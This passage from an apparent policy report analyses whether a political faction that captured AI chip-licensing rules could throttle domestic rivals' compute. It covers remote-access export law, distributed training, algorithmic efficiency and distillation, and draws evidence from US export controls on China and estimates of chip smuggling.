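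Whether a faction could shut off chips that a rival rents abroad also depends on who can sign the licences. The international version of flexHEG needs only one signature to renew a licence, so the host country's government could keep the rival's rented chips running even if Washington objected. Under a purely American scheme, the faction could let the licences of a whole foreign data centre lapse, but the governments of the centre's other customers would conclude that American chips were unsafe to depend on. A faction struggling for survival at home might accept that, but it would probably try quieter methods first.

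### The law on remote access

Export law is the obvious way to block rentals abroad quietly. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies since 2022, but for years it was unclear whether those companies could rent the same chips in a third country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, had advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

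BIS reversed this position in November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre if they know the centre gives companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than a set amount of computing power. ChinaTalk puts that amount at roughly 760 H100s. The rule applies according to where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so an American AI company can still rent as much as it likes. The agency also introduced licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand but exempted buyers with American headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

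A faction could still make use of this rule. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad need a new authorisation if their owner starts to use them for restricted customers. BIS can also impose a licence requirement by telling a company that particular chips risk ending up in that use. If a throttled rival rented space in a Johor data centre that also had Chinese tenants, BIS could send the centre such a notice, and it would look like routine enforcement. The notice would put the centre's future chip supply at risk but would not stop the machines already running. Stopping them would require licences built into the chips.

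BIS could also reinterpret an existing rule. It now maintains that its 2023 regulations always prohibited renting computing power to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), although the companies involved had believed such rentals were legal. Stretching an export rule to cover an American customer would be far harder to defend in court, but BIS can act quickly. It put the November rule into force on the day it was published and gave existing providers 90 days to get a licence. A rival that started a 90-day training run when such a rule appeared would barely finish in time, and a court might take longer than that to hear a challenge.

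Congress may give the agency a firmer legal basis for controlling remote access. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS license remote access to controlled chips as it licenses exports. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (CM Trade Law, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, 2026). The Senate had still not passed it in mid-November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access*, and the bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a think tank that supports the bill, argues that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly.

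The bill's definition of remote access matters to a domestic rival. According to the summary on CongressDocket, it covers access "by a foreign person" over a network, which leaves out American companies. It also covers any other form of access that the Commerce Department specifies in regulations. The sponsors are concerned with China, and a court might well read that second part with that in mind, but a faction in control of the Commerce Department would read it more broadly.

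Companies may act before a court decides. Nvidia has been warning its customers about the bill for months, and has indicated that it will not sell to buyers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, Mint reports, citing CNBC. Nvidia did this when the bill had passed only one chamber. If foreign cloud companies came to believe they could lose their next shipment by serving a particular American customer, many would turn that customer away without any order from Washington.

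### Moving the company, or using someone else's model

A rival could easily move its files abroad. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send it to another continent in about 13 minutes, and 100 terabytes of training data would take less than a day. Stopping the rival's chips would not by itself block access to its disks, so it could still copy the files after its licences had lapsed. The November rule abolished the export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025, so there is now no export control specifically for weights.

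The rest of the company would move much more slowly. It would have to find a foreign data center with chips to rent, agree a contract, and adapt its software, which could be a large job if it had been using Google's or Amazon's own chips and could now rent only Nvidia's. It would also need engineers at the new site or a secure way for them to work remotely. The faction could still reach any engineers who stayed in the United States, as well as the company's bank accounts. A company that had rented a foreign site in advance and kept an up-to-date copy of its models there might resume work in days, though foreign intelligence services would want to steal that copy. A company that started looking only when its chips stopped would probably need months.

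A rival that only needs to use AI, such as a newspaper, a court or a campaign office, could instead buy access to a foreign company's model within minutes. For an AI company, this would be close to surrender, because it would be reselling a competitor's product. Foreign suppliers also could not quickly replace the American ones for a whole economy. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, a rough measure of the difference in size.

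The faction could also easily attack an opposition party for running its research on a Chinese model. A European supplier would be safer politically, but its servers would probably still contain American chips. The November rule already covers foreign computing power used to train or supply models for restricted customers, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If the faction managed to add domestic rivals to the list of restricted customers, it would therefore cut them off from foreign models that run on American chips as well as from foreign data centres.

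### Training on scattered chips at home

Rivals that could not leave might try to combine the small computers that the rules do not reach. Millions of people own gaming graphics cards, which can also do AI work. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming card from 2022, has about a third of an H100's peak speed. In theory, about 550,000 of them would match the 184,000 H100s needed for a training run the size of Grok 4's.

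Scattered chips are hard to pool for training because the connections between them are too slow. Developers train a model in steps. In each step, every chip processes its own batch of data and calculates how the weights should change, and the chips must combine their results before the next step can begin. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, a full set of changes is 140 gigabytes. Chips inside one server can exchange that in less than a second, but a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would need more than three hours. A large run has on the order of 100,000 steps, so the uploads alone would take about 35 years.

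Researchers have found ways to train models with much less communication between sites. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites average their results. Exchanging once every 500 steps would cut the 35 years to about 26 days, and compressing the updates would reduce this further. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the run makes less progress for the same number of operations. Each site also has to hold the whole model. The weights in this example need 140 gigabytes of memory, and training needs several times more, while an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes. The participants in such runs therefore tend to own data-centre servers. Splitting one model across many gaming cards would get round the memory limit but would need the constant communication that DiLoCo was meant to avoid.

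Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, is among the largest models that independent participants have trained over the ordinary internet. It has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Multiplying weights by tokens by six, a common rule of thumb, gives about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, or about a thousandth of the compute behind Grok 4. In 2025 the startup Nous Research set out to train a 40-billion-weight model on 20 trillion tokens in a similar way. By the same rule, that run would take about 1% of Grok 4's compute if completed. Developers may have attempted larger runs since, but a rival would need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of these two runs to reach the frontier of mid-2025.

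Combining whole clusters is much more promising than combining gaming cards. OpenAI has said that it trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, across several data centres. A leased line of 100 gigabits a second would carry the 140 gigabytes in about 11 seconds. Suppose universities and smaller companies lent a rival 50 clusters of 1,000 H100e each. With no losses, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 11 months. If infrequent exchanges wasted a third of the work, it would take about 16 months. By then, the largest training runs would have grown more than eightfold if the recent trend continued. The rival would also have to persuade 50 institutions to take its side, many of which depend on government grants.

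These methods also weaken the 1,000-chip cluster cap described earlier, which stretched a 90-day training run to nearly 25 years. If the rival's hundred islands could exchange results every few hundred steps and lost a third of their work, the same run would take about four and a half months. To prevent this, the authority would have to limit the total compute used to train a model, not just the size of each cluster. The receipts in flexHEG could make that possible.

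### Running models on scattered chips

Inference is much easier to divide, because a thousand cards in a thousand homes can each answer a different user's question without communicating with one another. A model with 30 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on one RTX 4090. The card reads its memory at about one terabyte a second and has to read the whole model for each token, so it could write at most about 67 tokens a second. At half that speed, a thousand volunteers' cards would produce roughly two billion words a day, far more than a party's research office could use.

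Larger models would not fit. One with a trillion weights would need about 500 gigabytes even after compression, or more than 20 such cards in the same room, linked by fast connections. The volunteers could also read the questions sent to their machines, which would rule out confidential legal work or work involving a journalist's sources unless the organisation bought its own cards.

Some training can also use scattered inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts its weights according to how well it did. Generating the attempts is inference, and it often takes most of the compute. For INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model from 2025, the startup Prime Intellect had contributors around the world generate the attempts while a central group of chips updated the weights. A rival with little hardware of its own could improve a model this way,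 but it would need a good one to start from.

All of this assumes that the rules exempt gaming cards, as flexHEG would. flexHEG is meant for data-centre chips, and extending its proposed sealed enclosures, owner registry and inspections to millions of homes would be very expensive and intrusive. It would also achieve little, because limited memory and slow connections already keep gaming cards out of frontier training.

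A faction might want to include gaming cards anyway, but Nvidia's attempt to restrict them went badly. In 2021 it limited how fast some new cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that more would go to gamers. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one model, and by May 2022 a mining company had software that lifted it completely. Owners who control their machines have plenty of time to look for such weaknesses.

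### Countries that host little compute

Most countries have much less computing power at home than the United States. Oxford researchers who mapped the main public cloud companies found data centres with AI chips in only 33 countries, and only 24 of those had chips suitable for training, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. In a country with no AI data centres, capturing the national authority over chip rules would gain a faction almost nothing, because its rivals would already be using computers abroad. To stop them, the faction would have to block their internet connections or payments, or persuade the foreign government that controls the licences to act on its behalf.

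Rivals would be more vulnerable in a country with one or two large data centres. A faction could take over the buildings and control nearly all domestic compute, so it would hardly need rules on the chips. The rivals' best protection would be access to foreign cloud services.

The European Union's planned Cloud and AI Development Act would in effect stop companies from outside the bloc from running cloud services for sensitive work, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*. That would make it harder for an American faction to reach European users through Amazon or Microsoft, but the Act would not replace the American chips in the servers. If those chips needed licences from Washington, a faction there could stop the computers of both a European government and its opposition, and a faction in a European capital would need American help to stop either.

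## Could better algorithms make up for lost chips?

Rivals left with legacy chips, a little rented compute or volunteers' gaming cards would get more out of them every year, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute it takes to reach a given level of AI ability. If a new method needs a third of the operations, 10,000 chips can do what took 30,000 before, and researchers say the "effective compute" of those chips has tripled. Better training data also counts towards efficiency, because it reduces the compute needed.

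Better algorithms multiply the compute a rival still has, so they don't help a rival with none. For rivals with some compute left, it matters a great deal how fast algorithms improve, and researchers disagree widely about that.

### How fast efficiency improves

The most cited estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance about threefold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collected test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It models prediction error with a standard formula, A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. To account for better algorithms, it multiplies N and D by factors that grow each year, as though newer models were larger and had seen more data than they really had. Training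 compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two yearly gains multiply. In the paper's preferred version, the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold improvement each year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from 6.3-fold down to 1.8-fold a year.

This estimate covers only pre-training, when a model learns from a large body of text. It leaves out post-training, when developers refine the model for particular tasks or teach it to reason at length before answering. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. One of the researchers has since conceded, in Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that this is false. He adds that, according to a critique by Parker Whitfill, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. Newer data left the central estimate at about threefold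 but widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability, on which GPT-4 has 1.60 points and GPT-5 has 2.65. They assumed that ability equals k × ln F + b, where F is the number of training operations, k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To measure k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. Their value for k comes from only twelve models in three families. Taken separately, the families give yearly factors of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

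The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, estimated how fast the compute needed to match an earlier AI result falls. For MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a researcher chose a series of ability levels and, for each one, fitted a trend line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The median across levels was a 16-fold improvement a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. Results for individual levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold. A commenter objected that a method with such a wide spread could not be reliable, but agreed that threefold was too low for catching up. The researcher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

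Later estimates of algorithmic progress still vary widely. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold a year including post-training, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold, though its author says the guess might change from day to day. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites a range of threefold to 60-fold.

The table uses these estimates to show how many months until a developer could match one of today's models using a tenth, or a thousandth, of the compute that went into it.

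| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | Wait with a tenth of the compute | Wait with a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7-fold | 28 months | 84 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 15 months | 46 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 12 months | 36 months |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 10 months | 30 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 7 months | 20 months |

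The last column applies to volunteers who pool scattered machines. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute, so a project of that size might match Grok 4 two to seven years after Grok 4's release.

For a rival trying to repeat a known result, the catch-up estimates are probably more accurate than the 2024 figure because they include post-training. But they are likely too high, since developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks the estimates use.

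### A rival with a tenth of the faction's compute

Better algorithms also help the faction. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given ability costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more ability over time, so the developers with the largest budgets go further than before. If everyone has the same methods, the leader keeps reaching new abilities first, and developers with less compute reach them later.

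Suppose the faction can use 5 × 10^27 operations for a training run and the rival can use 5 × 10^26, about as much as went into Grok 4. Suppose also that both sides use the same methods, which become three times as efficient each year. After about two years and one month, the rival's run would be equivalent to 5 × 10^27 of today's operations, enough to match the faction's original model. By then the faction's own run would be equivalent to 5 × 10^28, so the faction would still have ten times the rival's effective compute. Faster improvement would let the rival match the original model sooner but leave the ratio at ten.

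Because ability rises with the logarithm of compute, a tenfold lead in effective compute gives a faction only a modest lead in ability. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025, a rival with a tenth of the compute would score lower by 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 points, which is about 70% of the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The best models gain about 0.55 points a year, so a rival that always had a tenth of the faction's compute would trail it by about eight months. Using the three values of the coefficient k from Meta's model families instead of 0.168 gives a lag of between six and ten months.

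This assumes that the rival's compute grows as fast as the faction's. If the rules froze the rival's compute, the rival could improve only through better algorithms, which Ho and colleagues estimate would add about 0.3 points a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The rival would improve at a little over half the leaders' speed and fall another five or six months behind each year.

Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model scored higher with roughly a tenth of the training compute, according to MIRI's post. But the newer model writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, which made it more expensive to run despite its smaller size. A rival short of chips would save compute on training, then lose part of that saving whenever somebody used the model.

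### Fixed needs and contests

Whether a lag of eight months or two years would hurt a rival depends on what the rival does with AI. A newspaper that uses a model to search leaked documents, or a party that uses one to translate leaflets and sort letters from voters, loses little if the faction has a better model, as long as its own is good enough for the job.

Such users would also get more from their existing chips. *Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found that the price of running a finished model at a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, as quoted in MIRI's post. Epoch AI's range is 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of ability. Part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware and price competition between companies, neither of which helps a rival running its own old chips. After removing both factors, Gundlach and colleagues attributed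 about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. At that rate, a fixed set of chips could answer nine times as many questions after two years, with no loss of quality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the figure as 3.2-fold, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8, and notes that it comes from two benchmarks and a small number of open models.

The cost of matching GPT-3 has fallen, but the cost of training the best models has risen. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing power to train GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later a company called Mosaic claimed to get the same performance for a tenth of the price. But GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI up to $100 million in 2023, about twenty times as much as GPT-3, according to sources collected by Pilz and colleagues.

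*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found the same split in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The paper separated the effect of training compute on scores in MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, from the effects of release date and developer. Compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, where the compute used to train the top model grew about 5,000-fold. Over the same period, the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold. The data end before most of the current reasoning models appeared, so compute may explain less of the frontier today. If the result still holds, an AI company that sells access to the best models could not keep its position through better algorithms alone.

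Many of the rivals' needs fall between these cases, because the faction would be using AI against them. Pilz and colleagues point out that in zero-sum competition, where one side gains only by beating the other, even a small advantage can bring large rewards. Their examples include lawyers arguing in court and companies competing for an audience's attention, both of which have counterparts in a struggle for power. A campaign with an adequate model can write good speeches but may still lose if the faction's model writes more persuasive ones.

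Network defence works in a similar way. A fixed level of ability is enough to find known weaknesses, install updates and spot ordinary intrusions. But a faction with a stronger model might find flaws that its rival's model misses, and could break in before anyone repaired them. The defender would benefit from what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling, a point beyond which a better model adds little. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. A piece of software contains a finite number of flaws, so once the defender's model could find nearly all of them, a stronger attacker would gain little. Nobody has shown that current models are close to that point for large, complicated systems.

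### Secrecy and learning from other models

In the example above, the rival and the faction had the same methods. Developers used to publish most of their methods, but now keep many to themselves. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues conclude that new methods now spread mainly when employees change jobs, information leaks, or several teams discover the same thing.

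Mertens and colleagues find that improvements shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year. They judge shared and proprietary improvements equally important to the 50-fold reduction that major developers achieved, so a rival without access to those developers' secrets might have achieved only a sevenfold reduction.

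AI developers with restricted access to chips, however, would still have their own secrets, because chip rules would not take away what their researchers know. The larger danger is that those researchers would leave, since people who want to train the best models tend to go where the chips are. They would also take their former employers' methods to the faction's allies.

A rival can learn from a better model without knowing how its developer built it. In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers many questions, and a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the answers. The student can learn from worked solutions instead of extracting the same skills from raw text. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on GreaterWrong, argues that distilling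 leading models into smaller ones explains most of the fall in the cost of running models at a given level of ability.

Distillation would be very useful to an AI company whose chip supply was restricted. It could distil its own largest model, trained before the rules took hold, into a smaller one and serve more customers with the chips it had left. It could also pay for access to another company's model and train on the answers, which would take little of its own compute because the other company's chips would generate them. Or it could start from an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's, which Epoch AI describes as not too far behind the leaders in quality.

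Distillation is much less useful for overtaking anyone. It gives a small model abilities that a larger one already has, and Epoch AI notes that it does not by itself raise the highest level a developer can reach with a given amount of compute. The larger model's owner can also refuse to serve a competitor. According to MIRI's post, Anthropic reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to its Claude models. A faction could order the companies it controls to do the same to every rival. This would be hard to enforce while those companies sold to the public, because a rival could buy access through intermediaries, but much easier if the faction kept its best model for its own use.

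This is a reason to doubt that catch-up could continue at the speed MIRI measured. Its researcher deliberately included distilled models because existing models will normally help to train later ones. The 16-fold and 60-fold estimates therefore apply to a world where several companies sell access to strong models and some publish theirs. If only the faction trained leading models and nobody else could use them, rivals could not distill from them, and their progress would probably be closer to the lower estimates in the table.

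### Whether finding better algorithms takes many chips

A rival cut off from other developers' models and methods would have to find improvements itself, which may also take a great deal of compute. The most direct evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), also by Gundlach and colleagues, who trained small models with old and new designs at different scales to see how much compute each improvement saved. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved more compute relative to the older LSTM design as training runs grew. It needed 6.3 times less compute when the training run used 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16.

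This pattern favours whoever has more chips. In these measurements, each tenfold increase in compute raised the saving from the transformer about 2.6-fold. If a new design followed the same pattern and both sides adopted it, a faction with ten times its rival's compute would also get about 2.6 times the rival's saving. Measured by the compute the old design would need to match each side's results, the faction's lead would grow from tenfold to about 26-fold.

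In *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their results to a run of about 2 × 10^23 operations and attribute 91% of the total efficiency gain to two changes of this kind, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. All the other improvements they tested together gave less than a tenfold gain. One calculation in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts the gain from improvements that worked equally well at every scale at only 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 9% a year.

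These findings suggest that a rival with few chips could expect very little from better algorithms, but the largest of the experiments used 10^18 operations. Applying the results to runs of 10^23 means assuming that a trend continues over five more orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out post-training, and Gundlach and colleagues took their figure for better data from earlier literature instead of testing it.

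Experience inside the companies also suggests that compute matters for research. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said many ideas work at small scale but fail at large scale. A developer without a large cluster can't tell which ideas will work at large scale. Some good ideas would also look useless on a small model. For example, training GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time, even if someone had thought of it.

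OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. GPT-5 used roughly a fifth as much training compute, yet the two models performed similarly. This is good evidence that a developer can match a much larger training run with better methods. But OpenAI had more than twice as much total compute as xAI at the end of 2025, so it probably had more for the experiments that made the smaller run possible. A rival with a tenth of the faction's total compute would not have that advantage.

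The best evidence that a rival could make progress with few chips concerns data. Epoch AI notes that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a more likely explanation than new designs. Developers have moved from raw web text to carefully filtered or synthetic data aimed at the tasks they care about, and OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data. A company with few chips but plenty of money could keep paying experts to write examples and mark answers, and could run many small experiments. Mertens and colleagues found that even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency made 41 times better use of compute than those at the 10th. This suggests that trying many approaches can help, although some of the variation may come from models tuned for a particular kind of test.

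The faction could also spend money on data, and would have more chips for testing the results. If AI systems came to do much of the research, the faction could use those extra chips to run more of them. A rich and skilled rival could probably keep improving its algorithms under throttling, but it seems unlikely to improve them faster than the faction improves its own for long.

### What falling requirements do to the rules

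Better algorithms would weaken a cap on the size of training runs even if it were enforced on every chip. Suppose the rules forbade any run above 10^26 operations without approval, and algorithms became six times as efficient each year. After three years, a run of about 5 × 10^23 operations, roughly the size of the Covenant-72B run, would produce a model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations when the cap began.

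*The Closing Window* argues that governments trying to keep dangerous abilities out of reach would have to keep lowering the compute threshold. At some point control through compute would probably stop working, for example if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A faction trying to keep its rivals below a fixed ability would face the same problem, and its control would weaken every year.

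The faction would also have a respectable reason to tighten the rules, because regulators sincerely worried about dangerous models would be asking for lower caps and control over more kinds of hardware. Each change would bring smaller organisations under the authority the faction had captured. A cap that at first affected only a handful of AI companies could come to cover universities, state governments and eventually a newspaper's own servers.

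## What do the export controls on China show about throttling a rival?

No faction has ever restricted its rivals' supply of AI chips, but the United States has restricted China's since October 2022, when the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the most advanced ones there. Chinese developers, who had plenty of good engineers, kept the chips they had, bought weaker ones that Nvidia designed to comply with the limits, rented others abroad, and turned to smugglers and Huawei. An AI company cut off by a faction at home would try most of the same things, so the Chinese record is the best available evidence of how well those methods work.

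### Four years of changing rules

The US Commerce Department denies licences for the highest-performance chips by default, according to the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade. In October 2023 the department tightened the limits and extended them to more chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, a chip for the Chinese market that complied with the new limits. Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the department required a licence for them too, in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

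Those H20s had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, so the buyers paid more than $80,000 per H100e. An American company buying B300s in 2025 paid about $17,000 per H100e. This comparison somewhat understates the H20's value, because its large memory bandwidth makes it better at running models than its peak speed suggests, but the controls clearly made compute much more expensive in China.

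The controls were also slow to change. The department took a year to tighten its first rule and another 18 months to restrict the H20. An authority that could update the chips themselves would not have to wait until companies were selling chips that exploited a loophole. It could change the limit on every governed chip by the next renewal date, including those already delivered.

Washington then lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, and in December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200, a 2024 chip, has the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory. A January 2026 rule set the conditions, including that shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that this would allow up to a million chips.

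The Chinese government held back most of the H200s because it wants its technology companies to buy domestic processors. In November 2026 around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026). Nvidia had sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason. The same week, the new rule on remote access restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, their other main source of American chips.

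A throttled domestic company would take any chip it could get, so China's low stock of H200s is weak evidence of how many chips a determined rival could buy.

### How much compute China ended up with

China had about 1.9 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, or 9% of the world total. Judging by the proportions Epoch AI gives, about 1.2 million came from legal imports and Chinese manufacturers. Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the time, so all of China had only slightly more AI compute at home than one American company.

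Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. First, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations alleged had been diverted, nearly 300,000 H100e, and scaled up the total to account for undetected cases. Its median assumption, based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators detect a quarter of all diverted compute. This method gave about 530,000 H100e. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, which gave about 700,000. The combined 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range smugglers would have supplied most of China's compute.

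Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS 2025). At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year. ChinaTalk estimated total smuggling through the end of 2025 at about 452,000 H100e.

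Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a $3 billion gap is hard to explain that way.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, suggests how thinly China's compute is spread. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then calculated how many of Huawei's Ascend chips would fill them. They estimated that the site, when full, would have as much compute as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. They think only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly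 exceed it. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute.

In theory, all the chips at Huawei's Horinger site working together would need nearly seven months for a training run the size of Grok 4's, which 184,000 H100s could finish in 90 days. It would probably take longer in practice, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

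Huawei's own chips also depended on foreign parts. Its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, used processors from TSMC in Taiwan and high-bandwidth memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a third of them with stockpiled or smuggled memory and half with slower memory that Chinese factories can supply. The stockpile will probably run out by the end of the year.

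After that, Huawei's output will depend on how quickly Chinese companies learn to make high-bandwidth memory, so Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall even further behind Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China is expected to produce in 2028, it would make only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia that year. The stockpile delayed the shortage by a couple of years, but that did not give Chinese factories enough time to catch up.

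### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese developers have stayed surprisingly close to American ones given how little compute they have. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and by that measure every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

In another Epoch AI comparison, open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, but the two comparisons measure different things, so the lower figure does not show that China has been catching up.

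Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). The main evidence was Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In March 2026 the top American model had a rating of 1,503 and the top Chinese one 1,464, a difference of 2.7%. The Next Web (2026) contrasts this with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but those were differences in benchmark scores, not Arena ratings.

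Arena ratings work like chess ratings, so the percentage difference between two ratings means very little. A 39-point lead implies that users prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons. Most comparisons involve everyday questions that both models answer well, so Arena would be a good guide to whether a party's research office could manage with the weaker model, but a poor guide to who would win a contest at the limits of what models can do.

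The gap between American and Chinese models is larger on harder tasks. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China*, a market commentary, that a joint American and British assessment found the model significantly weaker than the latest American models at cyber tasks. A faction and its rivals would care more about cyber ability than about chat.

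The Chinese record is also a rough test of the earlier formula, in which ability rises with the logarithm of compute. The United States has had about seven times as much compute as China since 2022. For that gap, the formula gives a lag of about seven months, the same as Epoch AI's average. The match is partly luck, because the lag depends on how much compute each developer puts into its best model. Heffernan cites an Institute for Progress estimate that American developers have a 16-fold advantage in training compute. The formula gives a lag of about ten months for that advantage, while the Institute's own analysis gave 13.

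The Institute for Progress thinks distillation from American models closes about half of that 13-month gap, leaving about six and a half months. If that's right, a throttled developer would be about half a year behind if it could still learn from its competitors' models, and about a year behind if it couldn't. Distillation is hard to measure from outside, though, and Chinese developers may be closer partly because they have more American chips than official figures show. A study reported in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed to be sold to China.

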